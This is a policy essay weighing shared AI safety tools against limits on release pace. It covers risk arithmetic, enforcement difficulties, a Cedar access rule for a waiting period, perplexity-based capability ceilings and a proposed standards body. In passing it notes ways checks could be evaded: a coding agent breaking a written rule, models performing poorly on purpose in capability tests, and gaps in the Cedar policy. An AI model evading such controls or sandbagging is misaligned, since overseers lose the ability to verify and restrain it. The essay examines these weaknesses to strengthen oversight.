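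### Ten releases or thirty

The number of releases matters as much as the safety of each. If an industry makes ten releases and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%.

Shared tools might halve the risk of each release and make companies confident enough to release three times as many models. The total is then

1 − 0.995^30 = 14%.

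Every release is safer than before, and a disaster is nearly half as likely again.

| Releases | Risk of each | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The result reverses when the tools reduce the risk of each release by a larger factor than the number of releases grows. If they halve the risk, the industry is better off as long as it makes no more than 20 releases. If it makes 30, the tools have to cut the risk of each by two thirds, to below about 0.33%. The last row combines the better tools with a limit of ten releases and has the lowest total in the table.

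The example assumes that each release is equally dangerous. If thirty small releases add the same total capability as ten large ones, each may carry less risk, and developers may discover problems while the models are still relatively weak. A crude limit on the number of releases could then do harm by encouraging bigger jumps in capability. But risk also rises as models become more capable. If the first release had a risk of 0.5% and each later one had 1.05 times the risk of the one before, thirty releases would carry a total risk of about 28%.

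Nobody knows the true figures for frontier AI, so the table cannot show whether shared tools will raise or lower the total. It does show that supporters of tools alone need more than evidence that each model is safer than the last, because the total can still rise if companies build many more models or the models can do far more damage. Unlike tools, limits can control both the number of models and how much damage they can do, but limits have serious problems of their own.

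### Where limits fail

A limit binds only those who accept it or live under a government that enforces it. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that Trump rejected Amodei's September call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Los Angeles Times that the international cooperation needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" at present.

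Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If the gap were nine months and American developers halved their speed while Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would vanish in 18 months. After that, the most capable models would come from outside the agreement. A 10% slowdown would take seven and a half years to erase the same lead. Amodei relies on this difference when he argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

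This arithmetic may overstate the loss, because followers who learn from the leaders' models would slow down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other ways Amodei wants to preserve the lead: restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised copying of models' abilities. These would help an American limit last longer, but they also give China a reason to see the plan as an attempt to hold it back. Still, some cooperation has begun. Amodei welcomed the White House's moves in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

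It is also hard to check whether a company has slowed down. The newsletter Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, which mentioned postponing a model for "more than a month". The newsletter accepts that the schedule really changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But investor lawsuits are an odd way to enforce a safety promise, because they protect people who lose money on the shares.

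The 14-day rule is even harder to verify, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. An engineer who uses a new model to make training more stable may be reducing the chance of strange behaviour, improving the next model's abilities, or both. Mowshowitz expects similar trouble with compulsory risk reports, because he doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company could not game.

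Finally, limits can entrench the companies that are ahead, as Gomez objected in September. The danger depends on the kind of limit. A waiting period that delays everyone equally keeps the companies in the same order. Under a ceiling on capability, the leader has to stop first and the others can catch up, unless only the leader can afford the safeguards needed to go higher. Shared tools would make those safeguards cheaper. A company with a large lead might therefore prefer Amodei's waiting period, and a company close behind the leader might prefer OpenAI's ceiling.

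A company that slows down by itself avoids the legal risk of an agreed delay, but it gets no assurance that its competitors will do the same.

### Tools for checking that companies keep to a limit

Many of these problems involve measurement, which shared tools can help with, though their makers seldom advertise this use. An agreement on limits needs a way to measure how capable a model is, a record of what developers do with it, and someone outside the company who can examine both.

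| Limit | What someone has to check | Tools that would help | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Whether the new model worked on its successor | Agent identities, access rules and logs | Work on unrecorded systems, or capability research labelled as safety work |
| Ceiling on capability | How capable an unreleased model is | Common tests with private questions | Deliberately poor performance; gains from a better harness |
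| Safeguards before each threshold | Whether monitors catch bad behaviour | Planted examples of misbehaviour | Kinds of behaviour nobody planted |

A company could put a 60-day waiting period into the same Cedar language that an insurer uses to protect customer files:

```
forbid(
  principal == Model::"new-frontier-model",
  action,
  resource in Project::"capability-research"
)
when { context.daysSinceTraining < 60 };
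```

The rule would stop the new model from doing anything in the projects listed as capability research until the 60 days had passed. If each model had its own identity, the log would also record any attempt. This is much better than a written instruction to staff and agents. Tech Trenches describes a coding agent that twice broke a rule written in capital letters.

Someone would still have to decide which projects count as capability research, and a manager could avoid the ban by moving a project to another folder. Cedar would also skip the ban if a request did not include the number of days since training, because it skips any policy it cannot evaluate. An embedded evaluator could check the list of projects, test the rule with a forbidden request and compare the log with the company's processor use. Amodei calls such evaluators the key to making promises about pace verifiable. But Elham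 Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that independent audits would remain "company-controlled" until the companies' commitments were firm and public.

Measuring capability is less straightforward. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each word that actually comes next, and the perplexity of a text of *N* words is

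(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*).

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity has an advantage over many tests because it changes gradually and does not run out of hard questions. But according to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that it is difficult to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because the figures come from the company's internal code. A model could also stay within a perplexity limit while a better harness, the software that runs it, made it far more capable.

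A shared platform could fix part of this problem by keeping a private collection of new texts, agreeing on how to count words and letting outsiders run the measurement. It could combine the result with tests of agents that include the harness. Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common one, so there is some basis for an agreement. Without measurements they trust, outsiders would largely have to take developers' word that they were keeping to a limit. The tools don't depend on limits in this way, since a sandbox confines an agent whether or not anyone has agreed to slow down.

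### Hassabis's standards body

The US-backed standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July would combine shared tests with a power to stop releases. AI laboratories would pay for it, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for deception and risky behaviour by agents.

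At first, laboratories would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rule would apply to open and closed models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Altman and Musk all supported the idea to some degree. Amodei preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models, modeled on the one that regulates aviation.

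Hassabis's plan would have brought some order to the Fable 5 affair. Anthropic said the negotiation to restore its models had followed no rules or protocol. Under a standards body, testers would have checked the model against published criteria before launch, and flaws found later would have gone through an agreed repair process. But as TechCentral observed, the government would keep its power to impose export controls, so a determined administration could still bypass the body.

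Tom Wheeler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution and former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts the voluntary stage would work. He said comparable international bodies for banking and financial crime worked because those who ignored them faced real penalties, whereas voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". He also warned that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while giving governments an excuse to do little.

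The compulsory stage would address much of his criticism about penalties, since losing the American market would hurt any large developer. But no date or measurable condition triggers the move to that stage. A body that depends on the laboratories for funding might be slow to declare itself ready to block their products. Congress could reduce that risk by fixing a date in law and setting the laboratories' payments in advance.

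Foreign developers are a harder problem. Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make a Chinese company submit its models. The body could keep a model out of American cloud services, but it could not delete weights that people had already downloaded. Countries that use frontier models without building them would also not be represented on the board, even though its decisions could determine which models reach them.

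The proposal would make each release safer without limiting how many there are. With enough staff, the body could run 30-day reviews of thirty models at once as easily as ten. The review would also come too late to prevent a failure like the one in July, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. To cover such cases, the body would need authority over training and internal use, as Amodei's proposed regulator would have.
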